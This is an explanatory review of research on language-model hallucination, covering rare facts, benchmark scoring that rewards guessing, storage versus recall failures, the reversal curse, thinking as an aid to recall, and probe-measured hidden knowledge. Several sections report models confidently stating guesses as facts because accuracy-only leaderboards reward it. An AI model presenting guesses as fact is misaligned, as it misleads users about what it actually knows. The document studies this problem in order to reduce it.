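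More text about a rare fact should help a model learn it, but the number of rare facts is enormous. In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) state a theorem that the number of examples needed grows slightly faster than the number of unrelated facts to learn. Kandpal and colleagues estimated that models would have to grow by orders of magnitude to do well on the rarest questions, and saw more promise in letting a model look things up. But a search sometimes finds nothing, and the model must still either guess or admit that it found no answer.

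Developers could also try to add the missing facts in post-training. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) is the main warning against this. Kalai and colleagues summarise its result as showing that fine-tuning on new facts can lower the hallucination rate at first and raise it later. In Kaplan and colleagues' version of the experiment, the model became less accurate on facts it had already learned. Developers therefore have good reason to add missing facts during pretraining, or to stop fine-tuning early. Fine-tuning on a list of corrections could make the model more accurate on the corrected subjects but less accurate on everything else.

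### What right-or-wrong grading rewards

Some facts will stay missing whatever developers add, and the honest response to a question about one of them is to abstain. Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They asked each question once as written and once with an instruction to make a best guess.

| Model and instruction | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | No answer (%) |
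|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |

On the plain questions, o4-mini has the higher accuracy but gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers would rank it first.

In the rows with guessing, where GPT-5-mini, the cautious model, was told to guess, its share of correct answers rose by about 6 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 56. Roughly nine in ten of the extra answers were wrong, so it had mostly been declining questions it couldn't answer. Its low accuracy reflects missing or inaccessible facts much more than knowledge it was holding back.

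The comparison also supports the view that feedback limits honesty. The two models answer about the same number of questions correctly, but one admits ignorance on 63% of the questions and the other on 3%. A difference in factual knowledge can hardly explain that gap. Post-training is the most likely cause, although Kalai and colleagues don't describe how OpenAI trained the two models differently.

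Kalai and colleagues then reviewed ten benchmarks that influential leaderboards use or feature. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades answers from 1 to 10, with 3 or 4 for a response that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair one with factual errors. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below a hallucination.

The remedy they propose is an old one. India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT deducted marks for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and an error costs t/(1 − t), where t is a number between 0 and 1. A model that is right with probability p can expect

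p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

from answering. This is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. So t is the confidence above which answering pays. The table works out the expected score for three levels of confidence.

| t | Cost of an error | Answer only if confidence is above | Blind guess at a birthday | 70% sure | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0.003 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
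| 0.5 | 1 | 50% | −0.99 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 75% | −2.99 | −0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 90% | −8.97 | −2.00 | 0.50 |

The top row shows grading by ordinary accuracy, where even the blind guess scores better than abstaining. Giving t points for abstaining and nothing for an error leads to the same decisions, since it only rescales the scores.

### Putting the penalty in the question

No single value of t suits every use, because a wrong guess at an acronym does little harm, while a wrong figure for how many people a lift can carry could kill people. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the rule in each question, which they call an open rubric, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and abstain when it isn't.

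They tested whether open rubrics would make developers more willing to adopt a simple safeguard. The model answers each question twice, compares the two answers and abstains if they disagree. On SimpleQA without a stated rule, the safeguard lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, even though its score with a penalty of 1 rose from 0.05 to 0.28. Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed the same pattern. A company that competes on accuracy would have to accept a worse headline number in exchange for fewer falsehoods. Once the question stated the rule, the safeguard improved all four models' scores at every penalty. (At a penalty of zero, the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers, because abstaining would break the instruction. This is why the safeguard no longer reduced accuracy.)

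All four models abstained more when t was higher, but still not enough. At t = 0.75 and t = 0.9, each scored below zero without the safeguard, so it would have done better by declining every question.

Smaller models seem to hardly use the stated threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At t = 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention but instead lowered it by less than one percentage point. When the models had to answer, they got between 35% and 61% of the questions right, so many of these abstentions withheld correct answers.

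Poor self-knowledge could explain that result, since a model can't apply a threshold if it can't estimate how likely its answer is to be correct. Moon therefore stated in the prompt how likely a candidate answer was to be correct, so the model only had to decide whether to give it. The average score was 0.037, on a scale where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring the threshold. These models didn't compare the two numbers even when given both, so writing the penalty into the question isn't enough, and they would need training to act on it.

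Accurate confidence also matters, because a penalty for wrong answers can't prevent errors that a model rates as almost certainly correct. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* describes training six models to abstain when their own confidence was low. Afterwards, the models still answered 39% of all questions incorrectly, and in nearly all of these errors their confidence was too high for the method to flag.

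### How many errors are of this kind

The theorems don't establish what share of a current model's errors come from missing facts. They apply to calibrated base models, while people mostly use post-trained models. The 20% in the birthday example is an illustration, not a measurement of any corpus. The result about facts seen once also assumes that the answers follow no pattern, which is reasonable for birthdays but not for facts like which language people speak in a given town.

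The more general bound isn't only about data, because a judge can fail for other reasons. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. Nothing was missing from the corpus, but the model processes text in chunks of several letters, which makes counting letters harder. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 gets the right answer by spelling the word out first. The bound also assumes a corpus without falsehoods, so it doesn't cover the popular misconceptions that TruthfulQA tests.

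Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, looked for errors that missing knowledge can't explain. They wrote short biographies that fitted two similar scientists, added one fact that ruled out one of them, and asked the model which scientist the biography described. They also asked about the relevant facts separately. In one setting, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, and in many of the failures the model answered the separate questions correctly.

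Hu and colleagues still trace these errors to the corpus. In one of their examples, a model must choose whether Einstein or Fermi fits the description of a physicist who did *not* formulate special relativity. It may pick Einstein because his name appears so often with relativity. The cause would then be the balance of the data, even though the model has every fact it needs, and adding more facts about Fermi might not help much.

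Mohsin and colleagues object that hallucination is inevitable for every model, not just for base models. Their proof lists all possible models and all possible questions, then defines the right answer to question number *i* as something other than what model number *i* answers, so every model gets at least one question wrong. This shows that no model can answer everything accurately, but it is a much weaker argument about honesty, because the proof counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a fixed list of questions and answers, a calculator and the reply "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate.

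The argument that benchmarks influence training is also weaker than the arithmetic. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose data, architectures and algorithms by their benchmark scores, so tests that reward guessing produce models that guess. This is plausible, but their experiment changed the prompts and scoring for finished models and did not train any. Training runs that reward abstention test the claim more directly.

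### Benchmarks that penalise wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues doubted that separate hallucination tests would achieve much while the main leaderboards counted only correct answers. Some scoring has since changed. They note that Anthropic now reports a "net score", which adds 1 point for a correct answer and subtracts 1 for a wrong one. Artificial Analysis (2025), an independent model-testing company, launched the AA-Omniscience benchmark. According to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*, it has 6,000 expert-level questions in fields such as law, health and engineering. Scores run from −100 to 100, with no penalty for declining to answer, and Artificial Analysis explains that zero means as many wrong answers as right ones. This scoring corresponds to t = 0.5. The company has also added the test to its general index of model ability, as *Independent AI testing authority turns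 from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports, so wrong answers now lower a model's score in at least one prominent overall ranking.

Scores have risen quickly. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and Gemini 3 Pro led with 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. By early September 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6 Astra first with 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 second with 43.

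A higher score can come from more knowledge or from less guessing. We can roughly separate the two using the published figures, because the benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the percentage of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. bb.lv's *GPT-5.5 at the Top of the AI Rankings* (2026) gives GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%. Its wrong answers are therefore 86% of the remaining 43%, or 37% of all questions, and 57 − 37 gives the score of 20 that Artificial Analysis published. The other rows use the same calculation.

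| Model | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Neither, such as declining (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54 | about 41 | about 5 | 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57 | about 37 | about 6 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 46 | about 20 | about 35 | 26 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67 | about 24 | about 9 | 43 |

If the scoring stayed the same over this period, Claude Fable 5.1 scores well above Claude Opus 4.7 because it answers many more questions correctly, although it also gives slightly more wrong answers. If the penalty for each wrong answer were 9 instead of 1, Opus 4.7 would score higher. So part of the recent progress on this benchmark comes from greater accuracy, which is little evidence of whether models have become more likely to abstain when they lack the answer.

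MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate in September, at 1%. This shows that a model can have very little knowledge and still almost never present a guess as fact. The low rate doesn't prove good judgement, because a model that declined every question would have an even lower one.

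## The view that knowledge is stored but cannot be retrieved

AA-Omniscience gives a wrong answer the same penalty whether the model never learned the fact or learned it and failed to retrieve it. Calderon and colleagues call the first case an empty shelf and the second a lost key, and they argue that lost keys now cause most factual errors in the strongest models. If they are right, neither of the views described so far explains those errors, because the training data contained the facts, and rewarding a model for reporting what it knows can't help with a fact it fails to retrieve.

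### Testing storage and recall separately

Calderon and colleagues built a benchmark called WikiProfile from 2,150 facts in the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages. Each fact links two things in the order the page mentions them. For example, one page describes how three former members of the band Friends Again formed Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. The page mentions Love and Money before Paterson, so a *direct* question asks for Paterson and a *reverse* question asks for Love and Money.

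Each fact comes with ten questions:

- Two questions test storage. The model reads the page's text up to the point where Paterson's name should appear, typically about 100 words, and either continues the sentence or answers a question about the missing name.
- Four questions test recall without that text. Two are direct and two are reverse, and each pair has one version close to the page's wording and one in everyday language.
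- The other four repeat the recall questions as multiple choice.

Thirteen models answered every question eight times with thinking (writing intermediate text before the final answer) and eight times without, for a total of about 4.5 million answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded them. A model passes a question if more than half of its gradable answers are correct. It *encodes* a fact if it passes at least one of the two storage questions without thinking, and *knows* a fact if it passes all four recall questions. These definitions give five profiles.

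| Profile | Storage questions | Recall questions |
|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Passes at least one | Passes all four without thinking |
| Recall with thinking | Passes at least one | Passes all four only with thinking |
| Recall failure | Passes at least one | Fails at least one, even with thinking |
| Inference without encoding | Fails both | Passes all four only with thinking |
| Encoding failure | Fails both | Fails at least one, even with thinking |

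The next table gives the share of facts in each profile for six of the models, in per cent.

| Model | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Encoding failure | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 4.1 | 0.3 |
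| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 | 0.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro encodes 98% of the facts and GPT-5 encodes 95%. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro fails to recall 26% of the facts despite encoding them, and GPT-5 fails to recall 34%. With thinking, these figures fall to 11% and 12%. Of the facts each model fails to recall even with thinking, GPT-5.2 encodes 72% and Gemini 3 Pro encodes 87%.

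Making a model larger mostly helps it store facts. From the 1-billion- to the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, encoding failures fall from 85% to 23%, but recall failures rise from 13% to 32%, because the larger model can't recall many of the newly stored facts.

Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the obscure facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Of the facts it encoded, it could recall 63.3% of the obscure ones and 84.6% of the popular ones without thinking. So in this model, at least for facts on Wikipedia, rarity interferes with recall much more than with storage. Small models such as Gemma 3 4B are also much less likely to store obscure facts than popular ones.

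### How much of the gap comes from the test

A model counts as storing a fact if it passes either of two questions, but as knowing it only if it passes all four. This rule would produce a gap even if storage and recall were equally easy. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model passes each question 90% of the time and its failures are independent. It would then count as storing 99% of facts but knowing only 66%, close to GPT-5's results. Real failures are not independent, so the rule has a smaller effect in practice, though still some.

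When GPT-5 answers without thinking, it gets both direct questions right for 82.9% of the facts it encodes and both reverse questions right for 74%. It gets all four right for only about 65%. So for roughly half of the facts that GPT-5 encodes but doesn't "know", it answers both direct questions correctly and fails at least one reverse question.

If we count only the direct questions, GPT-5 without thinking still fails to recall about 16% of all the facts, over three times the share it fails to encode. With thinking, its pass rate on direct questions rises by about 12 points to roughly 95% of encoded facts, which makes recall failures and encoding failures about equally common, at 4 or 5% each.

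Switching thinking off may also put some models at a disadvantage. GPT-4.1, an older model without built-in thinking, recalls more facts directly than GPT-5 does, perhaps because GPT-5's training didn't emphasise answering without thinking.

A different weakness of the storage questions is that their 100 words of context can help a model guess. A passage about a Glasgow band from 1985, for example, rules out most of the world's bassists. Calderon and colleagues tried to choose facts that nobody could guess from the context, though they relied on a language model to judge this. Given the same passages, Gemma 3 1B encoded only 14% of the facts, so the text alone seldom reveals the answer. But a larger model has learned more about Glasgow's bands and can make better guesses. Running the storage questions on facts that first appeared after a model's training ended would test this directly, because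 any success would have to come from guessing.

The facts are also unusually easy to learn. Developers probably give Wikipedia a prominent place in training, and the researchers discarded any fact if a web search turned up several possible answers. A birthday that appears on a single personal web page would rarely be included. The 95 to 98% figures therefore describe clear, well-documented facts, and Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not hold for other sources. All of these results are compatible with Kalai and colleagues' argument about facts that a corpus mentions once.

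Other possible faults matter little. When Calderon and colleagues raised the pass mark from 50% to 99% of answers, the strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts, and recall failures made up a larger share of the errors. Another grader, based on GPT-5, agreed with the first on 98.2% of 4,160 answers. The researchers also inspected 237 facts on which four leading models had all failed at least one question, and removed the 43 with poor questions. None of these checks addresses the difference between passing any one question and passing all of them.

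### Hints and rephrasings

If a fact is stored but hard to find, a small hint should often be enough for the model to recall it. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested this on 16 open models with up to 72 billion parameters. They supplied the first token of the correct answer and let the model write the rest. They counted only answers of two or more tokens, so the hint never gave away the whole answer. The hint corrected between 40% and 50% of the errors in 13 of the models and a smaller share in the three weakest. A random first token lowered accuracy.

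The hint also carries information. Someone who doesn't know which city hosted the 1900 Olympics may well say Paris after hearing that it starts with "P". Results from a multilingual set of questions suggest that this matters. The hint raised the accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 by 20 points in English but only 9 in Russian, where the first token is often a single letter and so carries less information.

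Sok and colleagues therefore designed a control. They took questions for which the correct first token was not among the model's likely choices, and paired questions with the same type of answer, such as two whose answers are cities. They gave the model each question once with its correct first token and once with its partner's token, which was wrong for that question but to which the model had assigned about the same probability. If a hint only narrows down the guesses, the model should be equally confident after either token.

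Four models were more confident after the correct token than after an incorrect one on 60 to 67% of the questions, compared with 50% expected by chance. This is reliable evidence of some stored knowledge, but the models may still have been guessing on many questions. If a model always favoured the correct token when it had stored the fact and otherwise favoured one at random, these rates would mean that it had stored the fact for between a fifth and a third of the questions.

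The models could rarely use this knowledge without help. Sok and colleagues had the 8-billion-parameter Llama try 36 different first characters for its answer and choose the answer it rated best. This helped little, because the model usually rated its own wrong answer higher than the correct one.

Rephrasing a question gives the model no such hint. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) took questions that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B had got wrong and asked them again with different wording, instructions and settings for choosing words at random. They call an error a *semantic illusion* if at least one variation produces the correct answer. The name comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People answer "two" even though they know it was Noah. If no variation produces the correct answer and the model never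 expresses doubt, they call the error a *confabulation*.

With ten paraphrases, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions and 36% were confabulations. This suggests that most errors were retrieval failures, although ten paraphrases also give a model ten chances to guess correctly. Ten independent guesses, each with a 10% chance of being right, would include at least one correct answer 65% of the time. For the typical semantic illusion, Gemma answered about 17% of the paraphrases correctly and Llama about 13%, so the memory was fairly weak at best.

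The distinction still predicts which errors are easy to fix. Seven existing methods for detecting and correcting hallucinations, none of which were given the paraphrases, corrected 29.5% of the semantic illusions they detected and 3.9% of the confabulations. Kim and colleagues don't claim that confabulations show missing knowledge, because another paraphrase might still bring out the answer. The share of confabulations is therefore only an upper limit on the share of facts that the model can't reach.

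Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of phrasing in 104 statistical tests. This doesn't necessarily contradict Kim and colleagues, who counted individual answers that changed from wrong to right. Calderon and colleagues compared models' success rates with Wikipedia's wording and with everyday wording, and these rates can be equal even if many individual answers change in both directions.

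Kim and colleagues found that when they added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know", the share of confabulations fell from 36% to 4%, and the share of errors with expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. An error counted as uncertain if the model expressed doubt under even one of the variations, so this doesn't show that the models would abstain reliably. It does suggest that they have some sign that a fact is missing or can't be retrieved, and that the usual instructions don't get them to express it.

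### Facts stored in one direction

Much of the gap in WikiProfile comes from reverse questions, and researchers had seen this kind of failure before. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues fine-tuned language models on sentences about invented celebrities, such as one naming Daphne Barrington as the director of "A Journey Through Time". According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), models that learned such sentences with the name first were no more likely to produce the right name from the description than to produce random words.

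Calderon and colleagues think that models learn the link in both directions and fail only to recall it, because the models they tested handle reverse questions well in multiple-choice form. For nine of the 13 models, the reverse versions were even easier than the direct ones. But this doesn't settle whether the models learned the reversed fact, because a model that had stored the link in only one direction could pass the same test. Given the names of four bands, it could start from each band and check whether Bobby Paterson was its bassist, which is the direction it learned from Wikipedia.

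Under either account, the model holds the information but can't retrieve the band from Paterson, and the form of the training is a large part of the reason. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once with the order reversed but with names and similar phrases left intact. For the same amount of computation, these models did far better on reversed questions than models trained in the ordinary way. Golovneva and colleagues expect the problem to persist even in models trained on the whole internet, since most facts are rare and a rare fact may appear in only one order.

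The training objective also matters. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama, which learns to predict the next word from the words before it, with GLM, which learns to fill in gaps. On one reversal test, GLM got about 80% right and Llama got none. These models differ in many ways, so a second experiment provides stronger evidence: changing the objective used to fine-tune Llama raised its accuracy on the same test by about 70 points.

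### Facts stored in one wording

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) showed that a model can memorise a text perfectly and still be unable to answer questions about it. They invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each, giving their date and place of birth, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained small models from scratch on the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half the people, and tested them on the other half. Because the people don't exist, the models can't have seen the answers anywhere else.

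The result depended on how many versions of each biography the model had read. According to a companion paper with the same main title, *Physics of Language Models* (2023), a model that had read one biography per person answered 9.7% of the test questions correctly. Some of these answers were probably lucky guesses, since many of the invented people work in New York. When the model had read five versions per person, which gave the same facts in different words and with the sentences shuffled, accuracy rose above 96.6%.

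Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to find out why. When a model was trained on varied biographies of each person, a nearly linear probe could predict the person's details from the hidden states at their name. When a model was trained on only one version, it stored the details across the other words of the biography. It could reproduce the text because each phrase led to the next, but it could not retrieve the details from a question that mentioned only the name. Using a larger model, pretraining for longer, or changing the fine-tuning settings did not solve the problem.

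Two other changes did help. When the researchers mixed questions about half of the people into pretraining, instead of saving them for fine-tuning, the model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, although the training data included only one biography of each person. When they included varied biographies of some people, whom they call celebrities, the model also got better at answering questions about everyone else. This may help explain why large models can answer questions about obscure people.

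The experiment is artificial because it uses small models and a corpus containing only biographies. However, *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), which uses similar biographies, cites earlier evidence that small models trained on them store and use facts much as large models do. Real corpora usually describe a well-known fact in many ways, which fits Calderon and colleagues' finding that everyday wording is no harder for models than Wikipedia's wording. The risk that a model stores a fact but cannot retrieve it is greatest when the fact appears on only one or two pages.

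### Why thinking helps with simple facts

Thinking helps a model remember where a band first played, which is odd because there is nothing to work out. Calderon and colleagues considered three explanations. Thinking might make the answers more varied, so that a correct one turns up more often by chance. It might let the model infer the fact from other facts. Or it might help the model retrieve a fact it has stored.

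Variety alone can't account for the gains in models trained to think, because thinking made their correct answers more consistent from one attempt to the next. Inference is harder to exclude. Among facts that these models didn't produce without thinking, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the encoded ones and less than 20% of the others, as expected if it helps models find stored facts. But as Calderon and colleagues admit, a model that hasn't stored one fact about a band may also lack the related facts needed to infer it.

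In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced the thinking of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original text. Compared with no thinking, this filler raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, a corrected subset of SimpleQA, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on a set of simpler questions. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the benefit comes partly from the additional computation that each token allows. More filler helped only up to a point, about 2,000 tokens on SimpleQA Verified, and it never worked as well as real thinking.

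The rest of the benefit comes from the content of the thinking. Gekhman and colleagues listed the facts the model mentioned while thinking, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and asked the question again with thinking switched off and the list in the prompt. The list alone recovered most of the benefit, measured by whether any of up to 100 attempts was correct. A model that fails to recall a band's first venue may succeed after writing down the band's city and early history.

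The same process can also lead a model to a wrong answer, because the model writes the intermediate facts from memory too. Gekhman and colleagues checked these facts with a search engine and found that thinking that contained an invented fact was much more likely to end in a wrong answer. Favouring attempts without invented facts improved accuracy.

Reasoning step by step can also help a model recognise a falsehood. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?*, Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2025) asked an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to write false sentences and later to judge them. It detected 21.9% of them when it answered at once and 58.2% when it reasoned first. Results were better for popular subjects.

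### Data, training or neither

Calderon and colleagues suggest that developers should address encoding failures in pretraining and recall failures mainly in post-training. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude nearly the opposite about recall. They argue that fine-tuning often comes too late and that developers should rewrite rare texts in several ways before pretraining. Both can be right about different facts. A fact the model has read in only one wording may never be retrievable, while one it has read in many wordings may need only a better search method. The first failure is a fault of the data in a sense the usual debate overlooks, because the corpus contains the fact but states it in only one way.

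The effect of thinking is the best evidence that post-training can improve recall without adding facts. Models that developers had trained to think gave correct answers more often and more consistently when they did so. The Gemma 3 models, which thought only because they were prompted to, produced at least one correct answer more often, but their answers became less consistent. Calderon and colleagues caution that these groups also differ in size and data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of training.

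Rewards for honesty could instead lead a model that fails to recall a fact to abstain or to think longer before answering. To do either, it would have to notice that its first attempt at recall had failed. The strongest models recall 10 to 20% of the facts only with thinking.

Recall failures may also explain some of the probing results. Calderon and colleagues suggest that some knowledge that researchers can find only inside a model would appear in its answers if the context resembled the text it learned from. Gemma's failure to produce "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts may be an example, since every attempt began with the same question. If Gemma produced the name when given a passage about Swedish buses, the earlier failure would be one of recall.

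## How much more a model knows internally than it can state

Gemma's failure on the Volvo question is a single case, and much of the debate depends on how common such cases are. Counting them fairly requires measuring what a model knows internally and what it can state in the same way. Li and colleagues did not do this, because their probe labelled prepared answers while the model wrote its own. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues measured both by how well they ranked the same candidate answers to a question.

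### K, K* and hidden knowledge

Suppose a question has a few correct answers, such as "Paris" and "the city of Paris", and many plausible wrong ones. A scoring function uses the model to give each candidate a number. K is the share of correct–wrong pairs that it puts in the right order:

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (number of correct answers × number of wrong answers)

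The full definition averages this over every phrasing of the question. A tied pair counts as wrong, and random scores would give a K of about 0.5. K* is 1 if the scoring function gets every pair right and 0 otherwise.

K resembles the AUC, except that it compares only answers to the same question. A probe that detected only how famous a subject is could have a high AUC across a whole dataset, because models get famous subjects right more often. But its K would be zero, because it would give every answer to the same question the same score.

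The next step is to compare scoring functions. An *external* function may use only the model's output probabilities, while an *internal* one may also use hidden states. Gekhman and colleagues say that a model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal function has a higher average K than every external function, by a statistically significant margin. They tested three external functions:

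- *Answer likelihood* is the probability that the model writes the answer when asked the question. It is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens.
- *Length-normalised likelihood* is the *n*th root of that product for an answer of *n* tokens, so that long answers don't lose simply for being long.
- *P(True)* comes from a different prompt. The model sees the question with a proposed answer and must reply "A" for correct or "B" for incorrect. The score is the probability of "A" when those are the only two options.

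The two likelihoods measure how readily a model generates an answer, and P(True) measures how readily it accepts an answer it is given. The internal function was a linear probe on the hidden state after the model had processed the question and answer.

### The Volvo question under four scores

Gemma's scores for the question about the Volvo B58 show how far apart these measures can be.

| Candidate | Correct? | Likelihood | Length-normalised | P(True) | Probe |
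|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **2/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

The model assigns "Volvo" a higher likelihood than every wrong answer except "BMW", but it ranks "Volvo Buses" below all of them, so it orders three of the eight pairs correctly. Normalising for length reduces this to two, because it raises the longer answer "BMW Group" just above "Volvo".

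Gemma never writes "Volvo Buses" itself, but when somebody proposes that answer, it gives a 98% probability to "correct", a measure called P(True). Anyone could therefore get Gemma to confirm the fact, so it isn't hidden in the everyday sense. But Gemma would confirm the wrong answer "BMW Group" just as firmly, and only the probe separates the right answers from the wrong ones.

### The gap across 1,700 questions

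Gekhman and colleagues repeated this for about 1,700 questions and three post-trained models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The questions came from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and covered four relations: who someone is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician and who wrote a book. The researchers chose these relations because the answers are hard to guess and seldom ambiguous.

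For each question, they collected the model's default answer (always taking the most probable next token) and 1,000 random samples. For 64% of questions, these did not include the reference answer from Wikidata, so they added it. A larger model from another family, Qwen2.5 14B, marked each candidate right or wrong. In a check against human labels, between 91% and 100% of the answers it marked as correct were correct, depending on the relation.

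They trained the probe on 2,000 other questions, all of which the model answered correctly by default. For each question, the correct answer was the positive example, and a wrong answer sampled with high randomness was the negative one. If they had included questions the model gets wrong, the probe might have learned to detect whether the model knows the subject instead of which answer is right.

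The probe had a higher average K than any external score for every model and every relation. The gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. These figures are relative, so if the best external score had a K of 0.50 and the probe had 0.70, the gap would be 40%. The average gap doesn't mean that models conceal 40% of what they know, and it is unrelated to the 40% that Li and colleagues reported for LLaMA.

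P(True) was the best external score in every case. It is why Llama's gap is small, and the gap would be considerably larger if measured against likelihood alone. So Llama can express a good part of the knowledge it doesn't readily write if given the right second prompt, without the need for a probe.

The true gap could be larger or smaller than 40%. A better internal function than a linear probe might widen it, and a better prompt for P(True) might narrow it. The comparison also somewhat favours the probe, because it was trained on labelled examples of the same four relations, while the external scores used no examples. The researchers used only one phrasing of each question, although their definition calls for all phrasings. *LUMOS* (2026) points out that studies of this kind rarely check the model's training data, so it is unclear which of these facts the data contained.

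### Correct answers that the model never writes

For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was correct. Yet in 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate although the model had never produced it. Gekhman and colleagues also did a stricter count, which included a question only if no sample contained a correct answer in any wording, the model gave the reference answer a likelihood below 1%, and K* was 1. These conditions held for 7.2% of questions.

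Luck explains few of these cases when there are many candidates. A random ranking would put a single right answer first a fifth of the time when there are only four wrong ones, as for the Volvo B58. It would rarely do so for the questions about spouses, where the grader had to mark over 200 candidates per question.

The probe can't have succeeded by favouring probable answers either. Its training might well have taught it to do so, since the positive examples were the model's default answers and the negative ones came from very random sampling. But that habit would have counted against an answer the model never writes. A preference for neatly written names is harder to exclude. All the positive examples matched Wikidata's wording, and so does every reference answer that the researchers added. (Whether a probe's success reflects anything particular to the model it reads is a further question,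 which *Masked by Consensus* (2026) tests by comparing it with probes on other models.)

### What the gap is worth in practice

If a model ranks answers better than it writes them, one could sample many answers and keep the one the probe scores highest. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for each way of choosing.

| Method | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
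| Default answer | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Most frequent of 1,000 samples | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
| Highest likelihood | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
| Highest probe score | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Highest probe score, reference answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

Using the probe to choose among 1,000 sampled answers raises accuracy by only 2.5 points over the default answer. Adding the reference answer to the candidates raises accuracy to 32.0%. This is impractical because it requires knowing the answer beforehand, but it shows how much accuracy is lost when the models never generate the answer that the probe would choose.

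These averages can be turned into a rough breakdown of 100 questions:

- For 24, the model samples a correct answer and the probe picks it.
- For 21, the model samples a correct answer but the probe prefers a wrong one. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that many of these correct samples are guesses.
- For 8, the model never samples a correct answer, but the probe would pick it if somebody supplied it.
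- For 47, the model never samples a correct answer, and the probe would prefer a wrong one anyway.

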